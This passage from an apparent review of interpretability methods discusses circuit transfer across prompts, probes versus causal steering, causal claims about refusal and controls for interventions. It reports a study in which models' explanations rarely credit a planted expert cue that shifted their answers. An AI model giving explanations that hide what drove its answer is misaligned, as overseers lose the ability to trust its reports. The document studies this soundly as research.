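
The averaging in the third step assumes that the model handles all the prompts in the same way. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) looked for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a mixture of two tasks that the model handles differently, addition and entity binding (questions about which object is in which box). The circuit found on addition alone scored only −0.17 on entity binding, and the one found on entity binding alone scored only 0.12 on addition. But the circuit found on the mixture scored 0.92 on addition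 and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as well as the separate circuits did on their own tasks. Nearly all its connections came from one or both of those circuits. High faithfulness across a varied set of prompts is therefore no evidence that the model uses one mechanism for all of them.

### Evidence that circuits depend on the prompts

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. The prompts came from several templates, and the circuits fell into two groups according to template. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but had almost no connections in common across groups. They also found that circuits depended on the template in Pythia-160M and in two other tasks.

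They argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because nobody can test every template, and that interventions on a circuit may have unpredictable effects on new templates. In one example, they patched a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs on a different prompt, and the model favoured singular verbs instead. They also examined models whose training had forced most weights to zero, which tends to produce smaller circuits. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks, so it is unclear whether the models had merged several procedures into one.

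Circuits for single prompts are noisy. Wu and Barez (2026), in *Query Circuits*, compared them with circuits averaged over a dataset on indirect object identification, a task in which the model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". With 1,000 connections in GPT-2 small, the averaged circuit recovered about 65% of the model's performance on the dataset, and single-prompt circuits recovered less than 50% on average. Wu and Barez attribute this to noisy gradients and to scoring connections one at a time when their effects combine. In one case, the standard method failed to find a faithful circuit for a prompt, but circuits found on paraphrases of that prompt reproduced the model's answer to the original.

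The faithfulness score is also unstable for single prompts. For one multiple-choice question, the full model scored −0.04 on the clean prompt and −0.16 on the altered one, so the denominator of the faithfulness score was only 0.12. A circuit that scored 0.10 therefore had a faithfulness above 2. Wu and Barez sampled several candidate circuits, kept the best and used a bounded score. The circuits they found had 1.3% of a model's connections and recovered about 60% of its performance on an average MMLU question. Such a circuit may help explain one answer, but it doesn't support claims about other prompts.

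Noise alone can't explain why the agreement circuits clustered by template. But measuring their overlap shows only that the discovery method selected different connections for different templates, not whether a circuit found with one template would have worked on another.

Rai and colleagues tested this by writing 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, the complexity or the subject matter but not the rule for the right answer. For each variant, they found a circuit containing 5% of the model's connections and ran it on the other variants. They counted a transfer as a failure if the circuit was less faithful than the circuit found for that variant by more than sampling noise. The table shows the results for 136 pairs of variants across three models.

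| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Entity binding supplied 101 of the 136 pairs, so the totals mostly reflect that task and don't show how often circuits transfer in general. Circuits for sequence completion, where the model continues a repeated pattern, transferred every time. The test also counts any shortfall larger than noise as a failure, however small.

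In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on prompts that asked about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those prompts but only 0.27 on prompts that asked about the eighth. The change across positions was gradual. Circuits for neighbouring positions overlapped by 0.60 to 0.76, while those for the first and eighth overlapped by 0.41. The model seems more likely to combine mechanisms in proportions that vary with position than to switch from one mechanism to another.

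Transfer in only one direction may not mean that the mechanisms are separate. In Llama, a circuit from a group of three-number sums also worked on two-number sums, but a circuit from the two-number sums did not work on the three-number sums. We would expect this if the harder problem uses everything the easier one does and something more. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are better evidence of separate mechanisms. Their median Jaccard index was 0.45, against 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, so the index would have predicted poorly which pairs failed.

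### Evidence that some circuits are stable

In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) studied models that rate text from 1 to 5. They found circuits for three kinds of judgement: how grammatical a sentence is, how similar two sentences are, and whether one sentence follows from another. They repeated the search with reworded instructions, then with a further rewording that also renamed the prompt's field labels, for example from "Sentence:" to "Input:". For comparison, they split the original prompts into random halves and measured the overlap between the circuits from each half. The table shows the overlap between circuits of 100 connections.

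| Model and judgement | Two halves of the same prompts | Original and reworded instruction | Original and version with new labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grammar | 76% | 68% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, similarity | 75% | 60% | 32% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, inference | 62% | 74% | 48% |
| Gemma-3-12B, grammar | 35% | 56% | 34% |
| Gemma-3-12B, similarity | 77% | 59% | 46% |
| Gemma-3-12B, inference | 65% | 54% | 43% |

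Feldhus and colleagues conclude that rewording the instruction changes a circuit about as much as resampling the data does. That is roughly right, though in four of the six cases the overlap after rewording was 8 to 18 points lower than the overlap between halves. The version with new labels reduced the overlap by another 10 to 28 points. The model's attention heads may use a label such as "Premise:" to locate relevant text.

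There is also evidence that a circuit can still control a behaviour when the sentence structure changes. In *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) reduced the circuit for subject-verb agreement in Pythia-1b to 18 neurons and one attention head. Ten neurons at the subject encode whether it is singular or plural, the head moves this information to the position where the model predicts the verb, and eight neurons there affect the choice of verb. The researchers found the circuit using prompts from one template, such as "The key to the cabinet".

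To test the circuit, they replaced its activations with averages and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb disappeared. They also copied in activations from the matching sentence with the opposite grammatical number and measured how far the preference moved towards the model's preference on that sentence.

| Prompts | Preference lost with averages | Shift with copied activations |
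| --- | --- | --- |
| Original template | 78% | 83% |
| Subject relative clause in between | 86% | 89% |
| Object relative clause in between | 76% | 80% |
| Nothing in between | 67% | 78% |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 73% | 82% |

This is strong evidence that the circuit is not specific to one template. But the circuit failed when the researchers added an adverb, and a second head also carries some of the information. They built the circuit partly by hand for a single model, so the result does not show that automatic methods would find circuits this general.

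This need not contradict the finding that agreement circuits in GPT-2 small depend on the template, because the two studies used different models and asked different questions. Yao and colleagues asked whether one circuit controls the behaviour on other templates, whereas Wu, Tonin and Cevher asked whether a new search would select the same connections. Even in the same model, one circuit could control the behaviour on other templates although a new search would select different connections.

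### When different circuits share a mechanism

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) argue that this is common. In their main task, copying, the model is given a sequence of words, then some distracting words, then the start of the first sequence again, which it has to continue. They kept the task fixed and varied how common the words were in the training data. They extracted 75 circuits, three for each of five Pythia models in each of five conditions (four bands of word frequency and a mixed condition).

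Circuits from different bands did differ. In the largest model, with 1.4 billion parameters, their average overlap was only 0.37. But repeated searches within the same band overlapped by just 0.39, so nearly all of the difference came from the search itself. Several further tests suggested that the model was doing the same thing in every band:

- Connections that appeared in only one band's circuit improved accuracy on other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own.
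- Connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance, except in the smallest model.
- When the researchers copied the activations at the final position from a prompt in one band into a prompt from another, the model gave the first prompt's answer at least 94% of the time, again except in the smallest model. Copying within a band worked no better.

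Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundancy. If several routes in a model can carry the same information, a method that removes connections one by one has to keep some routes and discard others, and tiny differences in the data can determine which it keeps. On this view, a search finds one of many interchangeable circuits.

To check that these tests could detect separate mechanisms, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. One cue word required the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and another required it to ignore the prompt and use a memorised table. In six models, disabling attention heads damaged copying but not the memorised answers, and disabling MLPs did the opposite. The usual circuit search gave very different results for these six models than for word frequency. Circuits for the same route overlapped by 0.79 and circuits for different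 routes by 0.21, and connections specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

So different connections are not enough to show that two circuits use different mechanisms. Good evidence would be that each circuit fails on the other's prompts, that activations from one kind of prompt don't work when inserted into the other, and that disabling each circuit harms the model's answers only on its own kind of prompt. A circuit should also transfer between repeated searches on the same kind of prompt, because otherwise its failure on another kind may be noise. In the copying task, circuits from repeated searches did transfer almost perfectly, even when they shared few connections.

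By this standard, the seven pairs of variants that failed in both directions are good candidates for separate mechanisms, but Rai and colleagues did not report swapping activations between them or disabling one circuit at a time. The two studies' results are compatible, because using rarer words leaves the copying procedure unchanged, while asking about the eighth object instead of the first, or adding a third person to a sentence, may require a different one. Makou and colleagues tested models of at most 1.4 billion parameters, and their control task had two sharply separate routes, so their tests might miss a partial difference. They also tested subject-verb agreement with nouns of varying frequency and again found that circuits transferred well.

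Two prompts may also share part of a mechanism. Feldhus and colleagues compared prompts that asked for a rating from 1 to 5 with prompts that asked for a label such as "Yes" or "No" for the same text. The circuits shared components in the middle and later layers, which the researchers call a latent evaluator, but different attention heads led to the output. To test whether the shared components carry the same judgement in both formats, they copied those components' activations from a prompt that merited a top rating into a classification prompt that merited a negative label. In Qwen2.5-7B, this changed the answer to the positive label at least 99% of the time on four of five tasks. In Gemma-3-12B, it did so at most half the time on any task, and less than 4% of the time on two.

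The researchers attribute these failures to the heads that turn a judgement into a particular answer, but accept that the shared components may encode judgements differently in each format. Either way, finding the same component in two circuits is weak evidence that it has the same function in both.

### Using internals to predict answers to new prompts

An explanation of a mechanism should let researchers predict what a model will do on prompts unlike those they studied. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) gives an example from machine translation. When a model chooses a gendered word, researchers might find evidence that it uses a person's profession as a proxy for gender, or that it represents gender directly. If both findings are reproducible, the way to decide between them is to test the model on unfamiliar sentences for which the two explanations predict different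 translations.

In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether a model would answer an unfamiliar prompt correctly. One task asks whether an item's price falls between two limits. Earlier work had found that models solve it by checking the price against each limit, and the researchers could identify the part of the activations that held the result. The unfamiliar prompts changed an irrelevant detail, such as using a lira sign instead of a dollar sign, and these changes made the models less accurate.

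Their best method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the model still uses the known mechanism on a new prompt. The researchers take the relevant part of the activations from the new prompt and copy it into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answered correctly. If these runs now produce the answer that the model gave to the new prompt, the model has probably computed the intermediate result in the usual way, and the method predicts that its answer is right. In symbols, they estimate

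P(Y | V) = E_B[P(Y | V, B)]

where Y is the model's answer to the new prompt, V is the value they copied, and B is everything else in the activations, which they vary by using different familiar prompts.

Across five tasks, this approach improved the average AUROC on unfamiliar prompts by 13.84% over earlier methods, which used the model's confidence or probes trained to recognise correct answers. On familiar prompts, methods based on the mechanism were about as good as confidence or slightly better. The approach is promising because it checks whether a mechanism applies to each new prompt, whereas most circuit studies assume it does. However, researchers must first identify at least part of the task's mechanism and mark a set of answers. The approach also has to run the model on the new prompt, so it predicts whether an answer is correct, not what the answer will be.

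*Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) predicts which rule a model will follow on unfamiliar inputs before anyone tests it on them. The researchers trained many small models to classify strings of parentheses, using data that fitted two rules perfectly. One rule requires equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses. The other also requires the parentheses to nest properly, so "())(" satisfies only the first. Some of the models had a certain kind of attention head, and these usually applied the nesting rule to new strings.

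In one version of the experiment, the structures reliably predicted which rule a model followed, but removing them did not change its behaviour on the new strings, so they did not implement the rule. As with probes, a structure can predict a model's behaviour without causing it.

Predicting robustness on hard problems is at an earlier stage. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition based on 180 olympiad-level mathematics problems. Entrants have to predict whether a model that has solved a problem will also solve altered versions of it, for example with different numbers. The organisers tried two simple methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. A probe on the activations at the last token of the problem was right up to 58% of the time, and a classifier based on the model's confidence during its reasoning was right up to 69% of the time.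 Guessing would score 50%, and the reported uncertainties were about 8 and 10 percentage points, so the probe may have been no better than chance.

### Sampling prompts before naming a task

For a claim about a task, the number of templates matters more than the number of prompts. Six hundred sentences from one template contain many nouns but only one sentence structure. If a circuit works on all n templates in a random sample, its failure rate across templates could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at the 95% confidence level. This is about 53% for four templates and 10% for thirty. In practice, researchers write the templates themselves and tend to make them alike, so the true uncertainty is larger. Adding sentences from ordinary text, as Yao and colleagues did, helps correct for this.

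The templates should vary whatever might change the procedure the model needs. The studies above suggest varying the position of the relevant item, the number of people or objects, the sentence structure, the field labels and the answer format. Word frequency had little effect on the mechanism in the tasks Makou and colleagues tested, but it is easy to vary too.

Researchers should keep the templates separate at first, because pooling them before the search can merge several mechanisms into one faithful circuit. They can instead find a circuit for each template, repeat the search on fresh prompts from the same template to measure noise, and run every circuit on every other template. Each test should keep only the circuit's own connections. When Makou and colleagues kept all the outgoing connections of any component in their shared core, its accuracy rose by 0.22 to 0.85, enough to make an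 incomplete circuit look nearly faithful.

If no one knows in advance which differences between prompts matter, grouping the prompts by their connection scores can suggest which ones to examine. Rai and colleagues found that this grouping separated the prompt variants in all seven pairs where mechanisms failed to transfer in either direction. For the other pairs, it was not consistently more informative than random grouping, so the groups still need testing.

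Researchers should hold out some templates from the search. Before running the model on them, they should write down what the proposed mechanism predicts, and include prompts on which a rival mechanism predicts a different answer. If the circuit works on only some of these templates, they should say which kinds of prompt it covers, such as questions about the first few objects in a list, instead of claiming that it covers the whole task.

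## What tests must a claim about an internal mechanism pass?

A structure inside a model can predict the model's answers without causing them, as in the experiment with strings of parentheses, so a claim about a mechanism needs tests beyond successful prediction. The tests needed depend on the specific claim. For example, showing that researchers can read refusal from layer 12 takes a different experiment from showing that layer 12 makes the model refuse.

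### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, sort claims about internal mechanisms using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. Claims on the lowest rung, association, are about whether two things occur together. Claims on the next rung, intervention, are about whether changing one thing changes the other. Claims on the highest rung, counterfactuals, are about whether the outcome of a single past case would have been different if one thing about it had been different. Evidence from one rung does not justify a claim on a higher one.

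The running example is refusal. Suppose researchers have a set of prompts, some of which the model refused. Let h be the activation at some layer and y the outcome, refusal or compliance. To test for association, they train a probe to predict y from h. If it succeeds, then p(y | h) ≠ p(y), which shows that refusal is decodable from this layer but not that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might detect a dangerous topic and cause the refusal through a path that bypasses h, while also passing information about the topic to h.

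For intervention, researchers replace a layer's activation h with a chosen value h̃, let the remaining layers run as usual, and compare p(y | do(h := h̃)) with the normal refusal rate. If refusals become more common, intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. But this doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, because the model may normally refuse by a different route. It also doesn't show that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training.

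To test a counterfactual claim, researchers take one prompt x₀ on which a jailbreak worked and look for replacement activations h̃ that would have produced a refusal, meaning that y_{h←h̃}(x₀) is a refusal. If they find them, they can conclude that this change would have caused a refusal on this run, but not that it would do so on other prompts.

Joshi and colleagues argue that most patching experiments stop at intervention, even when researchers describe them in counterfactual terms. A counterfactual requires working out the background conditions of the actual run, changing one thing, and recomputing the outcome with those conditions held fixed. This is hard in medicine, where doctors can't treat the same patient twice under identical conditions. It seems easier with a language model, because researchers can rerun the same prompt with the same weights and random seed and change a single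 activation. It is still hard when the claim involves a human concept. To find out whether a model would have refused a request if it had recognised the request as harmful, researchers must know which change in activations amounts to recognising harm, and they can't learn that by rerunning the model.

Prompting studies also belong on the intervention rung because they change the input, do(x := x′), but they can't support a claim about any particular layer.

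Researchers can avoid much of this confusion by stating their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. The estimator is the procedure that approximates this quantity from data. For the refusal probe, the estimand is how well a linear classifier can predict refusal from the layer's activations. For the intervention, it is the average change in the refusal rate, over a stated set of prompts, when a stated value replaces the activation. The claim "This layer controls refusal" leaves out the prompts and the value. Setting an activation to zero, setting it to its average and copying it from another prompt define three different estimands, and one may show an effect when another shows none. Even with a well-chosen estimand, several explanations may be consistent with the same value, which is the problem of identifiability.

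In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence for them. About half could be read as asserting more than the evidence supported. For example, some papers claimed, based on patching results, that a component "encodes" a concept or that researchers had found "the circuit". Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can decode the concept, so the figure depends on how one reads such verbs and is better evidence of loose wording than of false findings.

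### Why a model may not use what a probe can read

A model's activations can encode the right answer even when the model doesn't give it. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), a 9-billion-parameter model answered "yes" to almost every question about short chains of relations. Yet a probe on its activations perfectly separated the questions whose correct answer was "yes" from the rest (AUROC 1.00).

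A probe can detect a property that the model doesn't use, because training lets the probe combine the activations in whatever way best predicts the label, while the model's later layers have fixed weights that respond to only some directions. The property may also be detectable because it correlates with something the model does use, or because it can be inferred from the words of the prompt.

Two studies from September 2026 tested whether the directions that probes find affect behaviour. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis et al., 2026) examined a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. The researchers gave the model factual statements with an instruction to answer deceptively, and it replied "True" or "False". The probe separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98. The researchers then used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into 16,384 features. They ranked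 the features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and separately by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" was to each one. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though chance would have produced fewer than one.

Next, they removed sets of features from the activation,

h′ = h − Σ fᵢdᵢ, summed over the features i in the set

where fᵢ is how active a feature is and dᵢ is its direction. They recorded how often the answer flipped and how far the probe's own score moved. The table shows the results for sets of 16 features.

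| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Largest contribution to the probe's score, counting activity | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Closest match to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Greatest sensitivity of the output | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the features that best matched the probe's direction moved the probe's score more than three times as far as removing those high in both rankings, but it flipped only half as many answers. The edit that flipped fewer answers also removed more of the activation (13.9% of its length, compared with 5.7%), so the size of the edit does not explain the difference. A researcher who treated the features that best match a probe as the causes of the model's answers would often be wrong.

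The study's title claims more than this, however. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the probe's whole direction, 18.1% of the answers flipped, so the direction does affect behaviour. The most effective set of features also came from the probe, once the researchers accounted for how active each feature was. And when they ranked features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%. In one test, 86 of 90 flips went from "True" to "False", which they treat as a sign of causal control. But the model had answered "True" to 710 of those 800 statements, so most flips were likely to go that way anyway. The study does establish, for one layer of one model, that a probe's weights alone don't reveal which features are responsible for its effect.

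Xun (2026), in *Lagged Coupling*, looked for the same gap during training. Xun tested six Pythia models, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters, on four types of task at eight points in training. At each point, Xun trained a probe to read the task's target variable and then added the probe's direction to the activations. Xun measured how much this changed the right answer's lead over the best alternative, in logits, and compared it with the effect of adding random directions of the same size at the same place.

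The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 in every model by training step 1,000 of 143,000. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and training stage, steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. Of the other five results, one was in the expected direction and four were in the opposite direction, all four within the first 2,000 steps. Chance alone would produce about two such results in 48 tests.

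Xun's result does not show that the models ignored the information. In the 12-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of the model's own answer scores rose from 0.52 to 0.91 over training, so by the end it was evidently using something relevant to the answer. Pushing along the probe's direction at one site did not act on whatever that was, but an optimised edit might have, as such edits did at random heads in Alpaca-7B. The test was also insensitive in the two largest models, where the typical effect of random directions (about 0.03 logits) was larger than the biggest effect measured anywhere in the study (0.016). And since the probes were nearly perfect after less than 1% of training, the target variable may have been obvious from the prompt.

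Other researchers have found similar gaps between what a probe can read and what steering can change. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), a probe could detect when a model would carry an error through its reasoning, but steering along the probe's direction had no more effect than steering along random directions. *Representation Without Control* (2026) tested a Gemma model for a pattern from research on human risk-taking. The model's answers varied with the prompt, and a probe could read the relevant condition, but steering did not control the answers. The paper concludes that sensitivity to prompts, readability and control are separate standards of evidence, and that meeting one doesn't guarantee meeting the others.

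Steering can also work where decoding fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) steered six models with function vectors. According to *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vectors worked even though the logit lens, a trained version of it and a small neural network all failed to decode the answer. The neural network also had to pass a control task, in which the researchers trained the same kind of network on arbitrary labels. A network that does nearly as well on arbitrary labels is memorising its training examples. Without this check, the study would have wrongly counted six more combinations as decodable.

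Researchers can directly test whether a model uses a property by intervening on it, but the result can be misleading unless they compare it with the right control.

### A cause that the experimenter supplied

When a model explains an answer it has already given, it may draw on what caused the answer, or it may construct a plausible reason from the answer alone. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) combined a prompting study with internal interventions to test whether the explanation draws on the cause.

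Eftekharizadeh added a cue to the prompt so that the cause of the models' answers would be known. Models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions twice, once as written and once after the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. The cue raised the share of answers naming X by 68 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 64 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65 in Qwen3-8B, but the models' explanations credited the cue in only 1.8%, 0.4% and 6.4% of cases, respectively. In a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, the cue raised the share by 30 points, and the explanations credited it in no more than 1.8% of cases.

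These transcripts are consistent with two possibilities. The model may never use the cue when it writes the explanation, or it may use the cue without mentioning it. More transcripts would not distinguish the two, so Eftekharizadeh examined the activations.

In the internal tests, the prompt always gave X as the model's answer and ended with "Why did you choose (X)? Because". A second version was identical except that the expert favoured a different wrong option, X′. The outcome, Δ, was how far an intervention moved the probabilities for the next token towards those under the second version. A value of 0 means no movement, and 1 means as much movement as changing the cue itself. The quantity of interest is

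specificity = Δ(I_C) − Δ(I₀)

where I_C is the intervention that should act through the cue, and I₀ is a matched control, built in the same way but without the information about which option the cue named. Suppose an intervention moves the probabilities by 0.10 and its control moves them by 0.07. The specificity is then 0.03, and 70% of the apparent effect is no evidence that the cue matters.

Eftekharizadeh applied this reasoning to three common kinds of evidence, each with its own control:

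| Evidence | What else could produce it | Control | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A few components carry most of the effect | The components matter for writing any text | Random components of the same type from the same layers | The top components had 1.85 times the control's effect, short of the required 2 |
| Activations copied from the answering run change the explanation | Any foreign activations would change it | Activations from a run in which the cue named another option | Movement of 0.194 with the original cue and 0.189 with the other |
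| Erasing a direction that predicts the cue changes the explanation | The fitting procedure yields effective directions whatever the labels | A direction fitted to scrambled labels | The control reproduced 61–76% of the largest effect |

The search for components could succeed when the effect was large. In earlier work with another form of the cue, it had found 24 of 476 components that together recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer. It did not find a comparable set for the explanation.

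The copying experiment shows why a single figure for a patching effect can mislead. Patching in activations with the wrong cue produced almost as much movement as patching in activations with the right one, so little of the movement was specific to the cue. The difference between the two results measures the cue-specific effect. In a version that controlled for prompt length, this difference was −0.0017 (95% confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022), so a real effect of about 2% remains possible.

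The recovered direction came closest to passing in the three original models. Eftekharizadeh estimated how each option named by the cue shifted the activations, and used the difference between the estimates for X and X′ as the direction v. In Llama-3.2-3B, the estimates accounted for 95% of the variance in the activation differences on held-out questions. Erasing the direction, with h′ = h − ⟨h, v⟩v, gave a Δ of 0.0028. This effect was tiny, but it was the largest cue effect from any fitted direction in the study, and it was reliably larger than the effect of a random direction drawn to match the usual spread of the activations. Fitting a direction to scrambled labels by the same procedure showed that most of the effect did not depend on the correct labels. With only the random control, the result would have counted as evidence that the explanation uses the cue.

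This control may be stricter than it looks. The scrambled fit still uses the same activation differences, and the options named in the cues explain nearly all the variation in those differences (R² = 0.95). A mixture of them therefore probably still carries some information about the cue. If so, the result shows that the effect was not specific to the tested pair of options, but not that it was unrelated to the cue. Eftekharizadeh concedes that scrambling also changes which pairs of options the fit compares.

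Researchers also have to measure the size of each edit, |⟨h, v⟩|, for both the target direction and its control. Erasing a direction removes the part of the activation that lies along it, so two directions scaled to length one can still produce edits of different sizes. In Llama-3.2-3B, the scrambled control's edits were 0.83 to 1.04 times the size of the cue direction's, so edit size does not explain why the claim failed there.

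### One qualified pass, and what a failure means

Eftekharizadeh set the passing criteria before opening the test data. The effect's confidence interval had to exclude zero, and the control had to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of its confidence interval. The control's effect also had to be within 0.10 of zero, which was easy to meet because the cue effects were so small.

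Llama-3.2-1B met all three conditions on one test, which replaced the part of the activation along the cue direction with its value under the other cue instead of erasing it. The effect was 0.00047 (interval 0.00020 to 0.00075) and exceeded both controls every time.

The audit of edit sizes weakens this result. The edit to the cue direction was about three times as large as the scrambled control's and twelve times as large as the random control's, and a larger edit can easily have a larger effect. The design is also flawed because changing the cue from X to X′ changes both which option the expert names and whether the expert agrees with the answer the model is explaining. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and both problems without changing the threshold for passing. Even without these problems, a pass would have shown little, because the effect was about 0.05% of the effect of changing the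 cue itself.

The failures in the other models support only the verdict "not established". They do not show that the explanations ignored the cue. The direction tests edited one token position at one layer (layer 2 or 3 in three of the models), chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. The cue's own words remained in the prompt, so the model could still read them through attention at other positions and in later layers. It could also use the cue in a form that no single direction captures. In fact, the scale for Δ presupposes that changing the cue's text shifts the explanation's probabilities to some extent. What remains unknown is how that influence travels through the model. (Whether models can learn to give more accurate explanations is a separate question.)

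A null result means more when the same procedure has produced an effect in a case where researchers knew there was one to find. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), the researchers planned to steer a model along a probe's direction and first tested whether this could change answers in cases where it clearly should. Steering changed none of the 400 answers tested. They had decided beforehand that such a failure would make the experiment uninterpretable, so they drew no conclusion from it.

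### Testing methods on circuits with known answers

All these tests compare one intervention with another, because nobody knows the true mechanism. Researchers can also build models with known mechanisms and check whether a method recovers them. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* with AgenticInterpBench, a set of 84 small transformer circuits with 163 annotated components.

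Each circuit began as a short program for a task such as counting or sorting. A compiler turned the program into a transformer, and further training made the transformer's weights resemble those of an ordinary model while keeping every component's role. Researchers call such models semi-synthetic. One takes a string and outputs, at each position, the fraction of characters so far that are "x". An MLP in its first layer marks each "x", and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks.

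The benchmark gives a language model agent the circuit and some examples of its inputs and outputs. The agent has to label each component with one of five roles, describe what the component does, and work out the overall task. Khan, Kohli and colleagues built an agent called HYVE, which inspects a component, proposes a role, and writes and runs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, HYVE tries again, up to three times. The table gives its scores with four underlying models, on a scale from 0 to 1.

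| Model | Role labels correct | Quality of descriptions | Task identified | Code that ran |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

An agent that gave every component the most common label would score 0.44, so the role-label scores overstate the quality of the labels. The stronger models' proposals usually followed from their observations, and most of the problems arose in testing those proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests, but nearly half of its code failed to run. Claude's tests often covered only part of the claim, though its code usually ran.

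An agent can also give the right answer without any evidence about the mechanism. The researchers gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HYVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HYVE did when both used the same underlying model, but it intervened on the circuit in only 15 cases. In four cases it inferred the task from the examples without loading the model. A correct description of the task is therefore weak evidence that an agent has understood the circuit, and descriptions of individual components are more informative.

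A method that succeeds on these circuits can find a small mechanism built from separable parts with definite roles. It may still fail on a naturally trained model, where several components may do the same job, one component may do several jobs, and there may be no short program to recover. Failure on these circuits, though, would be a good reason to distrust the method elsewhere.

The researchers' one test on a natural circuit supports this caution. They ran HYVE on ten components that earlier work had linked to adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. Human judges rated eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and only one of Gemini's, although Gemini had written the best descriptions on the benchmark. A good benchmark score therefore did not guarantee good explanations of a natural circuit. Gemini had often confused readability with use, treating a component as a cause because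 the logit lens could read the answer there. Ten components are too few to rank the models, and the researchers determined the correct roles from their own interventions rather than from a known program.

### A checklist

Before relying on the claim that a component or direction causes a behaviour, researchers should check five things:

- Held-out prompts: choose the site, direction and strength on one set of prompts, then measure the effect on others, including prompts from new templates.
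- Matched controls: repeat the intervention with the variable's identity removed, using scrambled labels or activations from a run with a different value. Another option is a vector for a rival target. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026) used this control, and its title states the result.
- Edit size: report how much each intervention actually changed the activations, for the target and the control alike.
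- Side effects: confirm that the output is still well formed and that unrelated behaviour has not changed.
- A prediction fixed in advance: write down the expected effect and what would count as failure before opening the test data. In Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the cue direction seemed to work on the questions that Eftekharizadeh used to settle the design (0.0018, with an interval above zero), but on the test questions the effect was −0.0006 and indistinguishable from zero.

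## Can a model's own explanation serve as evidence about its mechanism?

The simplest way to explain a model's answer by prompting is to ask the model why it gave that answer. The results of Eftekharizadeh's cue study are not very encouraging, because the models' explanations rarely credited the cue that had changed their answers, and internal tests did not establish that the explanations drew on the cue. But those models had not been specially trained to explain themselves, and others have found that such training helps a great deal.

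Even a true explanation may not be evidence about the inside of a model, because a model could produce one in three ways:

- It draws on the computation that produced the answer, for example because later layers read the same activations.
- It reconstructs a plausible reason from the text of the question and the answer, as a person who saw only the transcript could.
- It repeats a description that it learned in training and that happens to be true.

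Bayes' rule makes the difference exact. An explanation E is evidence for a mechanism M to the extent that the model is more likely to give E when it uses M than when it doesn't:

likelihood ratio = P(E | M) / P(E | not M)

If a model gives the same account of its arithmetic 95% of the time, whichever method it actually uses, the likelihood ratio between any two methods is 1. The account is then no evidence about which method the model used, even if the account is correct.

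### Adding 36 and 59

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how one of the company's models, Claude 3.5 Haiku, adds 36 and 59. They split its activations into features and estimated how much each feature contributed to later ones. They found two paths running in parallel:

- On the approximate path, features for adding a number near 57 feed a feature for adding a number near 36 to one near 60. This feeds a feature for sums near 92.
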